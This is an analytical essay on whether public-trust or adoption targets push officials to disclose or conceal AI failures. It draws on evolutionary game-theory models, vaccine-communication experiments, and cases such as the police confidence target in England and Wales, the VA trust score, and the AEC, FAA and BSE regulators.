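Officials act on the chance of exposure they perceive, which may be wrong. Suppose a ministry with a weight of 2 believes the chance is 10%, but it is actually 50%. The ministry expects to lose 4 by hiding the failure and 7 by disclosing it, so it hides the failure. Its true expected loss from hiding is 20. A trust goal might therefore lead officials to hide failures in a way that damages even the score the goal was meant to protect.

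The formula treats disclosure as a single choice, but the ministry can reconsider every month. If it waited until October, it would have to admit both the error and five months of silence, and would probably lose more points. If the loss from admitting the failure rose from 4 points to 7, the turning point would rise from 40% to 70%. An official who delays once may therefore find it harder to disclose later.

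In the formula, a larger fine always favours disclosure, but this does not hold in some models of company disclosure. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) describes a later result by Dye (2017), in which larger damages for non-disclosure lead to less disclosure. Investors who expect compensation worry less about what a seller may be hiding, so the seller loses less by staying silent. This "pure-insurance effect" depends on the money going to the people who were misled by the silence. A fine that the ministry pays to a regulator would not reassure claimants in the same way.

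The same review describes a model by Schantl and Wagenhofer in which firms disclose good news and very bad news but hide what lies between. They disclose very bad news because hiding it would damage their reputation too much. If ministries behave similarly, a trust goal would mostly lead them to hide moderately serious failures, such as an error that delays payments by a few weeks.

### When users, companies and regulators adapt

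The formula takes the chance of exposure and the size of the fine as given. In models from evolutionary game theory, populations of users, developers and sometimes regulators change their behaviour over time, as their members tend to copy whichever strategy has the highest payoff.

Bashir and colleagues define trust as checking less often. Their model gives users five strategies, and each check reduces the user's payoff. A user can always adopt the AI product, never adopt it, or check it every round and keep using it only if it was safe the last time. The fourth strategy is to check every round until the product has been safe several times in a row, and then check only occasionally. The fifth is to give up on the product after several unsafe rounds in a row, but still check occasionally in case it has improved.

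Whether an unsafe product is more profitable than a safe one depends on how many users check. In the simulations, a developer earns 4 from each user who adopts, pays 0.5 to make the product safe, and pays a penalty of only 0.1 if it is unsafe. Over ten rounds, an unsafe product is more profitable only if more than about 89% of adopters never check. The few users who check therefore also protect those who don't, because they make safety the more profitable choice.

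Each user would nevertheless rather leave the checking to others. When products have been safe for a long time, users who stop checking save money and lose nothing, so more users copy them. Once nobody checks, only a penalty larger than the cost of safety can keep products safe. With a smaller penalty, users in the long run keep using unsafe AI if it still does them some good on balance, and abandon it if it does them net harm.

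The penalty in the simulations was too small to meet this condition, yet developers still settled on safe products when the checking cost was low. At a checking cost of 0.5, the population cycled between safe and unsafe products. At a cost of 1, most users stopped checking, developers took advantage of them, and adoption collapsed. Easy checking can therefore make up for weak penalties, at least for a time, which is an argument for publishing failure reports. The model also gives a reason to worry about campaigns that raise trust without improving products, because if they persuade people to check less, they bring the population closer to the point at which developers profit from unsafe products.

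But developers in this model cannot choose whether to disclose a failure. They are either safe or unsafe, and a user who checks always learns which. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the "partial visibility of incidents", so their results support disclosure only indirectly.

An earlier model, in *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024), gives regulators incentives similar to those an adoption target would create. It assumes that a regulator receives funding only when people adopt AI, for example through taxes on AI sales. In the main example, the funding is worth 4, enforcing the rules costs 0.5 and punishing an unsafe developer costs another 0.5. For every adoption, a regulator therefore earns 4 if it does nothing, 3.5 if it enforces the rules and 3 if it also has to punish someone. Users cannot tell lax regulators from strict ones, so lax regulators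 always do better, and harsher punishments for developers do not help because nobody imposes them.

Alalawi and colleagues test two remedies. In the first, the government pays regulators for catching unsafe developers. This works for a while, but once developers comply, regulators have nobody left to catch, so they stop looking and unsafe products return. In the second, users know each regulator's record and adopt AI only if the regulator is effective. A lax regulator then earns nothing and an effective one still earns 3.5, so regulators, who still depend on adoption, now gain by enforcing. This fails if enforcement costs 5, because an effective regulator then loses money even when everyone adopts.

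This resembles the turning point in the ministry's decision. An official who wants adoption or trust has a reason to do the job well if the public can see the quality of the work, and a reason to cut corners if it cannot. Alalawi and colleagues suggest that evaluators register the tests they plan to run and later report how they handled unexpected findings. Registering tests would also help with the problem Dye identified, because outsiders would know there was a result to ask for.

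The second remedy may be fragile. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had the language models GPT-4o and Mistral Large play the same game. The models tended to trust less and break the rules more than the theory predicted, and with Mistral Large, making trust conditional on the regulator's record produced little trust. This is weak evidence about people, since the players were chatbots reading descriptions of payoffs. But Alalawi and colleagues chose their payoffs for illustration, and nobody has yet tested their predictions on real regulators either.

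### Who does the exposing

Journalists are often the ones who find hidden failures. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) recall in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* that the news site Vox uncovered contracts that stopped departing OpenAI employees from criticising the company. OpenAI removed the clauses after the story came out. Such contracts reduce the chance of exposure because they silence the people most likely to know about a failure.

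The model has no government. Users can pay to follow a news outlet that investigates developers and is right 90% of the time, or follow a free one that is right only half the time. They can also ignore the news and adopt every product or none. Developers earn 0.4 from each adoption and pay 0.1 for safety. If everyone who does not follow the accurate outlet adopts every product, developers earn more by being safe once about 31% of users follow that outlet. If the outlet were right only 70% of the time, about 63% of users would have to follow it.

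Here too, success weakens the incentive to keep watching. Once most products are safe, users stop paying for news and adopt everything, so unsafe developers enter the market until the news is worth paying for again. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting points, and in 38.6% of them the population ended with only unsafe products and no users. A trust goal could set off a similar cycle. If a ministry has been open for years, reporters and auditors may trust it enough to stop checking it closely. The chance of exposure then falls, perhaps below the turning point, where a ministry seeking trust does better by hiding failures than by disclosing them.

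The model covers only harm to people who choose whether to use a product, so it does not fit housing claimants, who have no such choice. It also assumes that each user follows at most one outlet and that no outlet is biased for or against AI.

*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) includes journalists' incentives in a similar model. An outlet that does not investigate has to guess, and it gains reputation when it is right and loses some when it is wrong. Suppose all users follow the outlet, its guesses are wrong half the time and it loses 1 for each mistake. An investigation that costs 0.5 is then worthwhile for any reputational gain from being right, but one that costs 5 is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds 9. When investigation is worthwhile, reporting on developers can produce safe AI even without effective regulators. Balabanova and colleagues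 conclude that developers and regulators, as well as AI systems, should be more transparent because this makes investigation cheaper.

A ministry can also make investigation harder, for instance by refusing requests for documents or limiting what an auditor may see. With a 50% chance of exposure and a weight of 2 on trust, the ministry's average loss is 20 if it hides the benefits error and 7 if it discloses it, so it discloses. Suppose obstruction would cut the chance of exposure to 10% but add 2 to the ministry's loss. Hiding the error would then mean an average loss of 6, including the 2 for obstruction, so the ministry would hide it. With a weight of 1 on trust, it would still disclose, because it would lose 3 by disclosing and an average of 5 by obstructing and hiding. A high chance of exposure therefore makes it safe to put a heavy weight on trust only if the ministry cannot lower that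 chance.

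## What admitting a failure does to public trust

Most of the useful evidence on how much trust an organisation loses by admitting a failure comes from experiments on COVID-19 vaccines. Health authorities wanted as many people as possible to accept the new vaccines, but some of what they knew about them was unwelcome. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, the political scientist Michael Bang Petersen says politicians who want to end a pandemic quickly have an incentive to play down a vaccine's faults.

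### Openness and vague reassurance

Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance*, tested whether playing down a vaccine's faults works. They recorded their hypotheses in advance and ran experiments on representative samples of more than 13,000 people, half Danish and half American. Participants read about an invented vaccine. Some read an open and favourable description, such as 70% effectiveness with serious side effects in one person in 10,000. Others read that the vaccine was less effective or less safe than a flu vaccine. A third group read vague descriptions, such as that the vaccine was "sufficiently effective" or its side effects "acceptable".

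People who read the open bad news were less willing to be vaccinated, but they trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing either, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, by Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, reports that the open bad news reduced willingness barely more than the vague phrases did. An official who chose the vague phrases would therefore have gained very little uptake and lost some of the public's trust.

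However, Kerr, Freeman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* that the experiments had no control group, so we cannot tell whether openness raised trust or vagueness lowered it. This matters for the benefits ministry because it could also say nothing. The Danish and American results are good evidence against a soothing press release about the 1,200 wrong refusals, but weaker evidence against silence.

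Kerr, Freeman and colleagues did include a control group. In January 2021 they gave some of 2,097 British adults no information and others detailed results from a real vaccine trial. One version was a table showing that 90.1% of vaccinated people had pain at the injection site, compared with 18.8% of those given a placebo. The difference between readers and the control group in willingness to be vaccinated was within the margin of error. But the table was mostly good news, because it also showed that the vaccine was 95.5% effective for people aged 18 to 65.

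Research on nuclear power also found higher trust alongside lower acceptance. In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) rewrote persuasive official texts to give risks as well as benefits, state uncertainties and describe the quality of the evidence. They showed 1,034 British adults either the persuasive or the balanced version of a text about building a new nuclear power plant. Readers of the balanced text rated its producers' trustworthiness at 4.63 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.35 among readers of the persuasive text. Yet readers of the persuasive text were more supportive of building the plant. The researchers had not asked participants about the plant beforehand, so the persuasive text may have raised support, the balanced text may have lowered it, or both.

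A similar experiment on vaccines, with 1,959 people, found no significant difference in trust or in willingness to be vaccinated. Kerr and colleagues think this is because most participants already believed the vaccines were safe and effective, and balance made little difference to people who agreed with the message.

### When the bad news comes later

An organisation can also prepare people for bad news. Stedtnitz and colleagues tested this with 2,165 British adults in December 2020. Some participants saw a single estimate of an invented vaccine's effectiveness or its risk of serious side effects. Others saw the same estimate with a range around it, and some of them also read why an exact figure was impossible. Later in the survey, everyone learned that the vaccine had turned out worse than the estimate, at the pessimistic end of the range.

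Giving a range did not initially make people less willing to be vaccinated. The only drawback was that people who read the longer explanation of the safety figures rated the vaccine 0.16 points less safe on a seven-point scale. After the bad news about effectiveness, people who had seen a range were more willing to be vaccinated than those who had seen only the single estimate. After the bad news about safety, the difference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. One reason may be that the risk rose only from 2 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000, which many people did not find surprising. In both cases, the range did little to protect people's opinion of the vaccine itself.

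*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) reports a smaller experiment, with 328 British adults, that measured trust in whoever supplied the figures. Stedtnitz and colleagues did not measure this. Half of the participants imagined a government representative announcing on the news that a vaccine was 60% effective. The other half heard that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise figure, and that there might be things "we don't know yet". Both groups then imagined looking up the best research and finding that the true figure was nearer 40%.

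Both groups trusted the representative equally after the announcement. After the contrary research, trust and intention to be vaccinated fell further in the group that had heard the confident version. Trust in the two groups then differed by 0.34 standard deviations. This means a randomly chosen person who had heard the cautious version would be more trusting than one who had heard the confident version about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The cautious representative had also been wrong, since 40% was outside the stated range, so admitting uncertainty seems to have reduced the loss of trust even after a mistake.

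Experiments in other fields give mixed support. Batteux and colleagues describe research in which people blamed intelligence forecasters less for missing a terrorist attack if the forecasters had expressed uncertainty. Expressing uncertainty made no detectable difference for geological forecasts. In a financial experiment, people lost trust in forecasters who had sounded too certain, but kept their money in the investment. If people reacted the same way to an AI failure, they would blame an overconfident ministry and not the software it had bought.

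In crisis communication, "stealing thunder" means revealing one's own crisis before others do. The theory is that an organisation suffers less damage and seems more credible when it breaks the bad news itself. The vaccine experiment by Batteux and colleagues comes close to testing this, because participants found the bad figure in outside research, but neither version of the representative admitted a mistake. A direct test would tell one group that the representative had volunteered the 40% figure and another that a newspaper had uncovered it.

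The suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine in 2021 provides evidence from outside experiments. *Information and vaccine hesitancy* uses survey answers from more than 35,000 people in 28 European countries, collected from mid-February to late March, when 17 of the countries suspended the vaccine. It found that hesitancy had been growing since the roll-out began and that the controversy added relatively little to it. *Sustained COVID-19 vaccine willingness after safety concerns over Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine* reports that people in a Danish panel, surveyed before and after the first reports of blood clots, remained willing to be vaccinated. The suspension was probably the closest thing to a large public recall in any of the vaccine research, and people still got vaccinated. But trust in the relevant institutions gradually declined across Europe over the same weeks, so the authorities' openness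 did not visibly increase trust in them. Too much else was happening to know how the suspension itself affected trust.

### People who already distrust

Candour can increase trust even among people who start out sceptical. In both experiments by Kerr and colleagues, people who began with a negative view of vaccines or nuclear power trusted the balanced text and its producers more than the persuasive one. Only the strongest supporters of vaccination, about 14% of that sample, trusted the persuasive text slightly more, and they trusted both texts a great deal.

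German research is less encouraging. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Wegwarth, Hertwig and colleagues (2024) asked 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines to rank four messages by trustworthiness. The fully transparent message, which gave the benefits and harms as absolute numbers, was ranked first by 28.3% of participants. A message that gave only a 90% effectiveness figure, with no mention of harms, was ranked first by 29.0%. The most misleading message, which made the benefits look large and the harms look small, was ranked first by 19.1%.

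These people had already heard two years of official messages, which may be why the wording of one more hardly mattered. About a third said that communication by politicians and scientists had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of these, 91% had found it incomprehensible, and the most common main reasons were that official claims did not match what happened and that many vaccinated people caught the virus despite the promised 90% effectiveness. These are recollections, and people often misremember why they changed their minds. Still, they fit the experiment by Batteux and colleagues, in which overconfidence reduced trust in the official. Candour may be better at preventing distrust than at reducing it once it has formed.

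### What researchers have tested on AI

Researchers have hardly begun to test how people react when a company or public body reports its own AI failure. Most of the closest experiments test labels that tell readers AI helped write something. Such a label discloses a practice that some readers dislike, but it does not necessarily mean that anything went wrong.

Prajod (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, showed 40 people news stories with no label, a one-line label or a detailed account of how journalists had used AI. Trust scores on a questionnaire and subscriptions fell only with the detailed account, but participants checked sources more often after either disclosure. If trust means checking less often, as in Bashir and colleagues' model, even the one-line label reduced trust. With only 40 participants, the experiment could also have missed a small effect of the one-line label on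 questionnaire scores.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a label on an article about universal basic income. The label made readers think the article less accurate but had limited effects on anything else, such as their support for the policy or their worries about misinformation. Darden School of Business' *AI disclosure dilemma* reports that revealing AI use lowers trust in news by the same amount whether the disclosure is voluntary or required. This counts against the argument that a voluntary admission is good evidence of honesty, since readers did not trust outlets more for volunteering it. In a survey that the school cites, 92% of people wanted proof that humans had checked AI-generated material, so people apparently want this information even though they think less of whoever provides it.

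Warnings about errors are closer to failure reports. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested real-time warnings about possible risks in chatbot answers. Participants came to see the answers as less correct, but their overall trust in chatbots fell by only 0.07 points, which was not statistically significant. One participant still had "fairly high" trust but was more aware of when an answer needed a second look. This resembles calibrated trust, and a survey score would not have captured it. The small drop also supports the suspicion that general trust scores barely respond to particular failures, although a warning that an answer may be wrong is much milder than news that a system has harmed someone. In older research on automation, people kept relying on an engine-monitoring system even after a simulated catastrophic failure.

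Two other studies address the subject indirectly. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) uses scenarios based on reported incidents to study how people perceive the risks, not whether they trust an organisation that admits to an incident. In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025), people rated invented companies that differed in five respects, including transparency and reliability. Transparency and benevolence (considering the benefits to society and listening to customers) had the largest effects on trust.

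But transparency in this experiment meant explaining the technology. Reliability mattered less, and Prissé and colleagues think this is because participants assumed the technology worked well enough for them. Reporting a failure would challenge that assumption, so a company could not count on getting the same credit for it.

In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in August, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, blames the public's negative view of AI less on warnings by AI leaders than on a "crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry that goes back decades. He also doubts that a marketing campaign would help. Amodei has a stake in the question because he has issued many such warnings himself. But if he is right, companies that admit failures have less trust to lose than they may fear, because much of their audience already distrusts them.

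### Acceptance of a product and trust in an institution

The experiments measured whether people accept the product, for instance by agreeing to be vaccinated, and whether they trust the people who tell them about it. A government may confuse these two outcomes when it sets a trust goal.

| | What people learned | Acceptance | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petersen and colleagues | The vaccine's faults, openly stated | Lower | Higher, in health authorities |
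| Kerr and colleagues, on nuclear power | Risks and uncertainties as well as benefits | Lower than after a persuasive text | Slightly higher, in the text and its producers |
| Kerr and colleagues, on vaccines | The same | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Stedtnitz and colleagues | A range, then a worse result | No loss at first; higher after bad news on effectiveness | Not measured for the source |
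| Batteux and colleagues | A range, then a worse result | No loss at first; a smaller fall later | No loss at first; a smaller fall later |
| Prajod | Detailed account of AI use in news | Fewer subscriptions | Lower, in the news |

An adoption target measures only acceptance. If an official has promised that 60% of businesses will use AI, a frank statement about a popular product's error rate could reduce the number of users this year, and any respect the statement earns the government will not appear in the figures. Wegwarth and colleagues give an example of how pressure to increase uptake can lead officials to shade the facts. While trying to get more people vaccinated, Anthony Fauci, then chief medical adviser to the US president, raised his estimate of the vaccination rate needed for herd immunity in steps, from 60–70% to 85%. By their account, he explained that his earlier statements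 had not exactly reflected what he believed, because he had adjusted them to what he felt the public would accept.

A goal of raising trust in the institution could instead encourage officials to disclose failures. Evidence from Denmark and the United States suggests that a health authority judged by its own trust score would do better to describe a vaccine's faults openly than to gloss over them. The gain may be small, as it was in the nuclear experiment, but openness would serve both the official's interest and the public's.

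Most surveys of trust in AI measure something between acceptance of the technology and trust in the institution behind it. The KPMG–Melbourne survey measures how willing people are to trust AI systems, which is closer to accepting a vaccine than to trusting a health authority. A government trying to rise in its rankings might therefore lose ground by admitting a failure, much as it would under an adoption target. The benefits ministry's score covers trust in both government and AI, so it could rise or fall after an admission, as some people might think worse of the software and others better of the ministry.

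### How far the vaccine results apply to AI

The health authorities in these experiments were describing a product that somebody else had made, whereas the benefits ministry would be admitting its own mistake, which has already left families behind on their rent. People may respect an organization for reporting another's failure but still blame one that reports its own. The results from Denmark and the United States therefore probably apply better to a regulator that announces a defect in a company's software than to the company, or to a ministry that ran the software badly.

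The cases also differ in whether people can refuse the product. Anyone could refuse the invented vaccine, but housing claimants cannot refuse the ministry's system, so admitting a failure would hardly reduce its use. Other agencies can still decide not to buy the software, and a small firm can decide not to subscribe to a chatbot. An official with an adoption target would have most to fear from reporting failures in products that people can easily turn down.

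AI failures may also be harder to describe in a way that people accept. Stedtnitz and colleagues conclude from earlier research that the public reacts better to uncertainty expressed in numbers than in words, and worst to disagreement among experts. Likewise, *The effects of quality of evidence communication* notes that numerical ranges often have only very small effects on trust. A vaccine's side effects can be given as a rate, and the ministry could say about as clearly that its software wrongly refused 1,200 claims. But a developer whose chatbot occasionally gives dangerous advice may not know how often it does so, and experts may disagree about why. Statements like "We are not sure how common this is" have reduced trust in some experiments. Not knowing the cause might matter less than not knowing the rate, since explaining why an exact figure was impossible made little difference in Stedtnitz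 and colleagues' experiment.

Most of these experiments lasted a few minutes and concerned a single piece of bad news. A ministry that reported openly might have to publish a new failure every few months, and it could look honest after the first admission but incompetent by the fifth. Nobody in these experiments heard a second admission from the same source.

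## How public bodies behave when public confidence is their goal

A few public bodies have been held accountable for public confidence over years, which is a harder test than one piece of bad news in an experiment. The police in England and Wales came closest to the position of the invented benefits ministry, because their only national target from March 2009 to June 2010 was a survey score. Other bodies, such as the American nuclear and aviation regulators, had no score to meet but had a legal duty to promote the industry whose failures they were supposed to find.

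### The police confidence target

In May 2008 four chief constables abandoned the government's performance targets, which they said distorted police priorities and encouraged unethical practices (Fleming and McLaughlin, *Through a different lens*, 2012). Within a year the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, had dropped every national target except one for public confidence. In the Home Office's *Home Secretary challenges police to be answerable to the public* (2009), Jacqui Smith announced that confidence should rise from 45% to 60% by March 2012. Each force also had its own target. Lincolnshire, which had the lowest score at 38%, was supposed to gain 20 percentage points, and Cleveland, which had the highest score, was supposed to gain 12.

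The score came from the British Crime Survey, a large household survey. Interviewers told people that the police and the local council were jointly responsible for dealing with crime and anti-social behaviour, and asked how much they agreed that the two bodies were dealing with the issues "that matter in this area". Everyone who agreed strongly or tended to agree counted towards the score.

In *Exploring public confidence in the police and local councils*, Charlton and Morton report how 18 discussion groups responded to this question in early 2010. Participants had formed their views of the police mainly from word of mouth and the news. They judged the council largely on services such as housing and rubbish collection, so dissatisfaction with those services could have lowered a police force's score. Some people gave no opinion because they felt they knew too little, and others because they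 found the wording ambiguous.

In the year to March 2010, 51% of respondents agreed with the statement, 20% disagreed and 29% had no opinion, according to Parfrement-Hopkins and Green, in *Public perceptions*. The government could have reached its 60% target by winning over just under a third of the undecided, without changing the mind of anyone who disagreed. That made publicity attractive, because many of the undecided had no direct experience of the police.

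Even so, much of the advice to forces was to police better. The College of Policing's *Public Confidence in the Police* analysed an earlier survey question and found that confidence depended most on whether people thought the police were dealing with what mattered to their community. The Home Office's *Improving public confidence in the police* (2009) recommended neighbourhood policing, better contact with residents, local newsletters and restorative justice, in which offenders meet their victims. The share of people who saw officers on foot patrol at least once a month rose from 38% in 2006/07 to 55% in 2010/11, according to the Home Office. The target can explain only part of this rise, because forces had started to expand neighbourhood policing before it existed.

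To raise public confidence, the government also spent £1.9 million advertising a "Policing Pledge", a list of ten promises about matters such as response times and public meetings. In March 2010 the advertising regulator ruled that the advertisements were misleading, which gave the public a new reason to doubt what the police said. Fleming and McLaughlin explain that the advertisements did not make clear that the promises covered only neighbourhood teams and that some forces had not signed up to the core commitments. Several people in the discussion groups had already dismissed the Pledge as spin, although others thought it could help them hold the police to account.

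Newsletters were cheaper and apparently more effective. *Influencing trust and confidence in the London Metropolitan Police* (Hohl, Bradford and Stanko, 2010) describes an experiment from the spring of 2008, before the target began. On 10 June, 17,117 households in three London wards received a newsletter about what residents had complained of, what the local police had done and how well it had worked. Households in four other wards received no newsletter. Interviewers questioned about 2,800 residents, roughly half before the delivery and half after.

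In the wards that received newsletters, the average rating of the local police rose from 3.13 to 3.29 on a five-point scale. In the other wards it fell from 3.41 to 3.35, a change small enough to be due to chance. The newsletter therefore seems to have added about 0.23 points, or a quarter of a standard deviation.

Ratings of how effectively the police dealt with serious matters such as gun crime fell after 10 June, by 0.14 points in the wards with newsletters and 0.42 in the others, on a scale with a standard deviation of about 1. Hohl and colleagues think the likely cause of the fall was the news, which was full of fatal stabbings and accusations of racism within the force. A newsletter about real police work gives residents useful information. It also softened the effect of bad news without any change in how the force handled stabbings or racism, which is what an official with a confidence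 target would want. The experiment did not test a newsletter that admitted a failure.

We can't tell how much the target achieved. Confidence was 46% in the year to September 2008, 49% in the year to March 2009 and 51% in the year to March 2010, so most of the increase came before the target took effect. *May ditches police pledges* (Russell, 2010) reports that Theresa May, Home Secretary in the new coalition government, abolished the target and the Pledge in June 2010 and told police chiefs that their mission was "to cut crime".

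### Crime figures that the police keep themselves

Nobody appears to have shown that the confidence target made the police record crime less accurately. The well-documented manipulation involved targets for crime itself. UK Parliament's *Why we can't rely on police recorded crime statistics* (2014) reports that a committee of MPs found strong evidence that the police recorded too few crimes, particularly sexual offences, and that numerical targets encouraged this. In UK Parliament's *Oral evidence*, the committee's chair called it "a very well-kept and widely-shared secret".

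*The use of targets in policing* (Curtis, 2015), a senior police officer's review for the Home Secretary, mentions reports that officers recorded burglaries as thefts and did not record some crimes at all. *Written Evidence from Dr Rodger Patrick* describes an earlier campaign against street crime, when officers persuaded themselves that many reported robberies were insurance frauds, so they made victims prove that their reports were genuine. At the time, only about half of robbery victims went to the police.

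The World Bank's *Government by numbers* reports that the police inspectorate found no hard evidence of manipulated crime records, but that 21% of the 17,000 police staff who chose to answer its survey said they had felt pressure to misrecord crime.

The two kinds of target may have had different effects partly because the police counted crimes themselves but did not conduct the confidence interviews. Civitas' *External examiners* (2014) reports the committee's concern about public bodies whose performance is judged on data they generate. Regular outside audits of crime recording had also stopped in 2007, according to Full Fact's *Police crime figures*. An officer who did not record a burglary improved the crime figures at once, but could raise confidence only if residents heard about the lower figures and believed them. Few would have, since 66% of people in the 2009/10 survey thought crime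 was rising nationally, although the same survey showed that people's experience of crime had fallen since 1995.

The confidence target gave the police a reason to accept higher crime figures, because Smith hoped that confident residents would report more crime. Abolishing the target may have made matters worse. Guilfoyle, in *Intelligent Policing*, points out that May replaced it with another national goal, cutting crime, and Curtis found that some officers took this as an order to bring the total down every year. They were now focused on a figure that the police produced themselves, whereas interviewers had measured confidence. After the MPs reported, the Police Foundation's *How should we use police targets?* still preferred measures of confidence to counts of crime.

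The confidence campaign may nevertheless have deprived the police of some information. After 2010, many forces kept the Pledge's response times as local targets, such as 60 minutes for less urgent calls. A constable told Curtis's review about visiting a terrified victim of domestic abuse. As the victim was about to explain what had happened, a colleague called to ask how long the constable would be, because another call was close to its time limit. The victim apologised for wasting police time and said nothing more. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how a promise meant to reassure the public can prevent an organisation from learning about a harm.

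The target also had a mixed record on openness. The Pledge promised residents crime maps and local crime information, which supports the hypothesis that a trust goal can lead to disclosure. But the police received about 3.5 million calls about anti-social behaviour in 2009–10, and nobody published such figures until HMIC's *Stop the rot* (2010) in September, three months after the target ended. Forces had been accountable for public confidence on anti-social behaviour for 15 months without publishing the number, though there is no sign that they withheld it to protect their scores.

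### The Veterans Affairs trust score

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care and benefits to veterans, has kept a trust score for much longer. Since 2016 it has asked veterans every quarter whether they trust it to "fulill our country's commitment to veterans". Army Times' *Trump claims big jump in VA trust scores* (2025) puts the score at about 55% at the start of Donald Trump's first term and nearly 79% at the end of 2020. In 2026 a VA bulletin announced a record 82%.

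The patients' comments collected with the VA's score are a good way to find faults. The VA says managers at each hospital and clinic can read them as they arrive, so a complaint can reach someone able to act on it. A national survey of confidence in AI would be much less useful for finding faults, because most respondents would have no particular system in mind.

The score is less reliable as a measure of how far veterans in general trust the department. The 82% refers to veterans who had used VA services in the last quarter of 2025, according to the radio station Chattooga 1180, so it excludes people who have given up on the department. If 80 of 100 patients trust the VA and half of the other 20 go elsewhere, the score rises from 80% to 89% although nobody's opinion has changed. The VA (2024) also put the average response rate to its health and benefits surveys at 18%, which it considered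 good for the industry, but this means that more than four in five of the people asked did not respond.

An outside poll suggests that the recent improvement is real. *VA Performance Polling Results* (2026) covers a February 2026 survey by the advocacy group Mission Roll Call of more than 2,200 veterans, 73% of whom relied on the VA as their main source of health care. Mission Roll Call's *VA performance improves as concerns over cuts fade, survey finds* reports that the share who said their trust had improved over the past year was 17 points higher than the share who said it had worsened. A month before the poll, *Breaking the PACT* (2026), by the Democratic staff of the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs, had accused the administration of an "ongoing assault on veterans". Both could be right, since patients may be happy with their own clinic while staff cuts lead to problems later. But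 a high score is politically useful. Trump boasted of a big jump in trust, although Army Times found that the score for medical care had risen slowly under both Biden and Trump, from 90.4% in March 2023 to 92.8% in August 2025.

No study seems to have tested whether the score affects what the VA discloses. The department's best-known concealment predates the score. In 2014, its inspector general found that about 1,700 veterans in Phoenix were waiting for care but were missing from the official waiting list. Managers had a target for short waits at the time, and staff produced the figures themselves, as with the British crime figures.

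In 2022 the VA's inspector general reported that a new electronic health record had sent more than 11,000 orders for care to a queue that nobody was monitoring, and that the VA's own safety staff had linked the fault to harm to 149 veterans. The inspector general is independent and does not answer for the VA's trust score, so had no reason to withhold the report to protect it. The VA's 2026 bulletin, produced by people who do have an interest in the score, reported a record high of 82% alongside news that the new system had been successfully introduced in Michigan.

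### Regulators that promoted what they regulated

Concealment is easier to find among regulators that also had to promote an industry. In 1954 Congress told the US Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage civilian nuclear power and to keep it safe. Three years later the commission published a study estimating that a severe reactor accident could kill up to 3,400 people. In 1964 and 1965, when companies were planning much larger reactors, researchers updated the study for the commission and found that an accident could be considerably worse. The commission did not publish the update and released the documents only in 1973, after critics threatened to sue.

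By 1974 most of Congress had come to accept that one agency should not both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. The Energy Reorganization Act gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and promotion to another body. Safety was one motive, but President Nixon also hoped that a separate regulator would license reactors faster during the oil crisis. Even so, after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the presidential commission under John Kemeny found evidence that a promotional philosophy still influenced the new regulator.

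The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a similar double mandate from 1958. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The Secretary of Transportation and the head of the FAA assured the public that the airline was safe. The public then learned that FAA staff had suggested in a February memo that the agency consider making ValuJet requalify for its licence to fly. The FAA grounded the airline in June.

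The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines, blamed the FAA as well as ValuJet and its maintenance contractor, partly because the FAA had not required smoke detectors and fire suppression in the type of cargo hold where the fire began. In October 1996 Congress removed promoting air commerce from the FAA's duties, although the agency is still required by law to encourage civil aeronautics.

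The FAA later kept another alarming document from the public. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, FAA staff estimated that the aircraft's flight-control software could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix it. The agency had warned pilots about the fault, but it let the aircraft keep flying, and a second one crashed in March 2019. The public learned of the estimate in December 2019, when a congressional committee released it. The FAA evidently still had reasons to reassure people, even though its promotional duty had been removed from the statute.

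Britain's Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food was responsible for both farmers' interests and food safety. Government scientists identified BSE, or "mad cow disease", in late 1986, and officials restricted information about it in the first half of 1987, partly out of concern for exports. For years afterwards, ministers told the public that beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. In March 1996 the government announced that the disease had probably spread to people.

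The BSE Inquiry under Lord Phillips, which reported in 2000, concluded that the government had not lied. Ministers and officials believed that the risk to people was remote and were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist reaction. The inquiry nevertheless called the reassurance campaign a mistake, because the public felt betrayed when the truth came out. Batteux and colleagues later found roughly the same effect on a small scale, when a confident official lost more trust than a cautious one after contrary evidence appeared. In 2000 a new Food Standards Agency took over food safety with a commitment to publish its advice, and the government abolished the agriculture ministry a year later.

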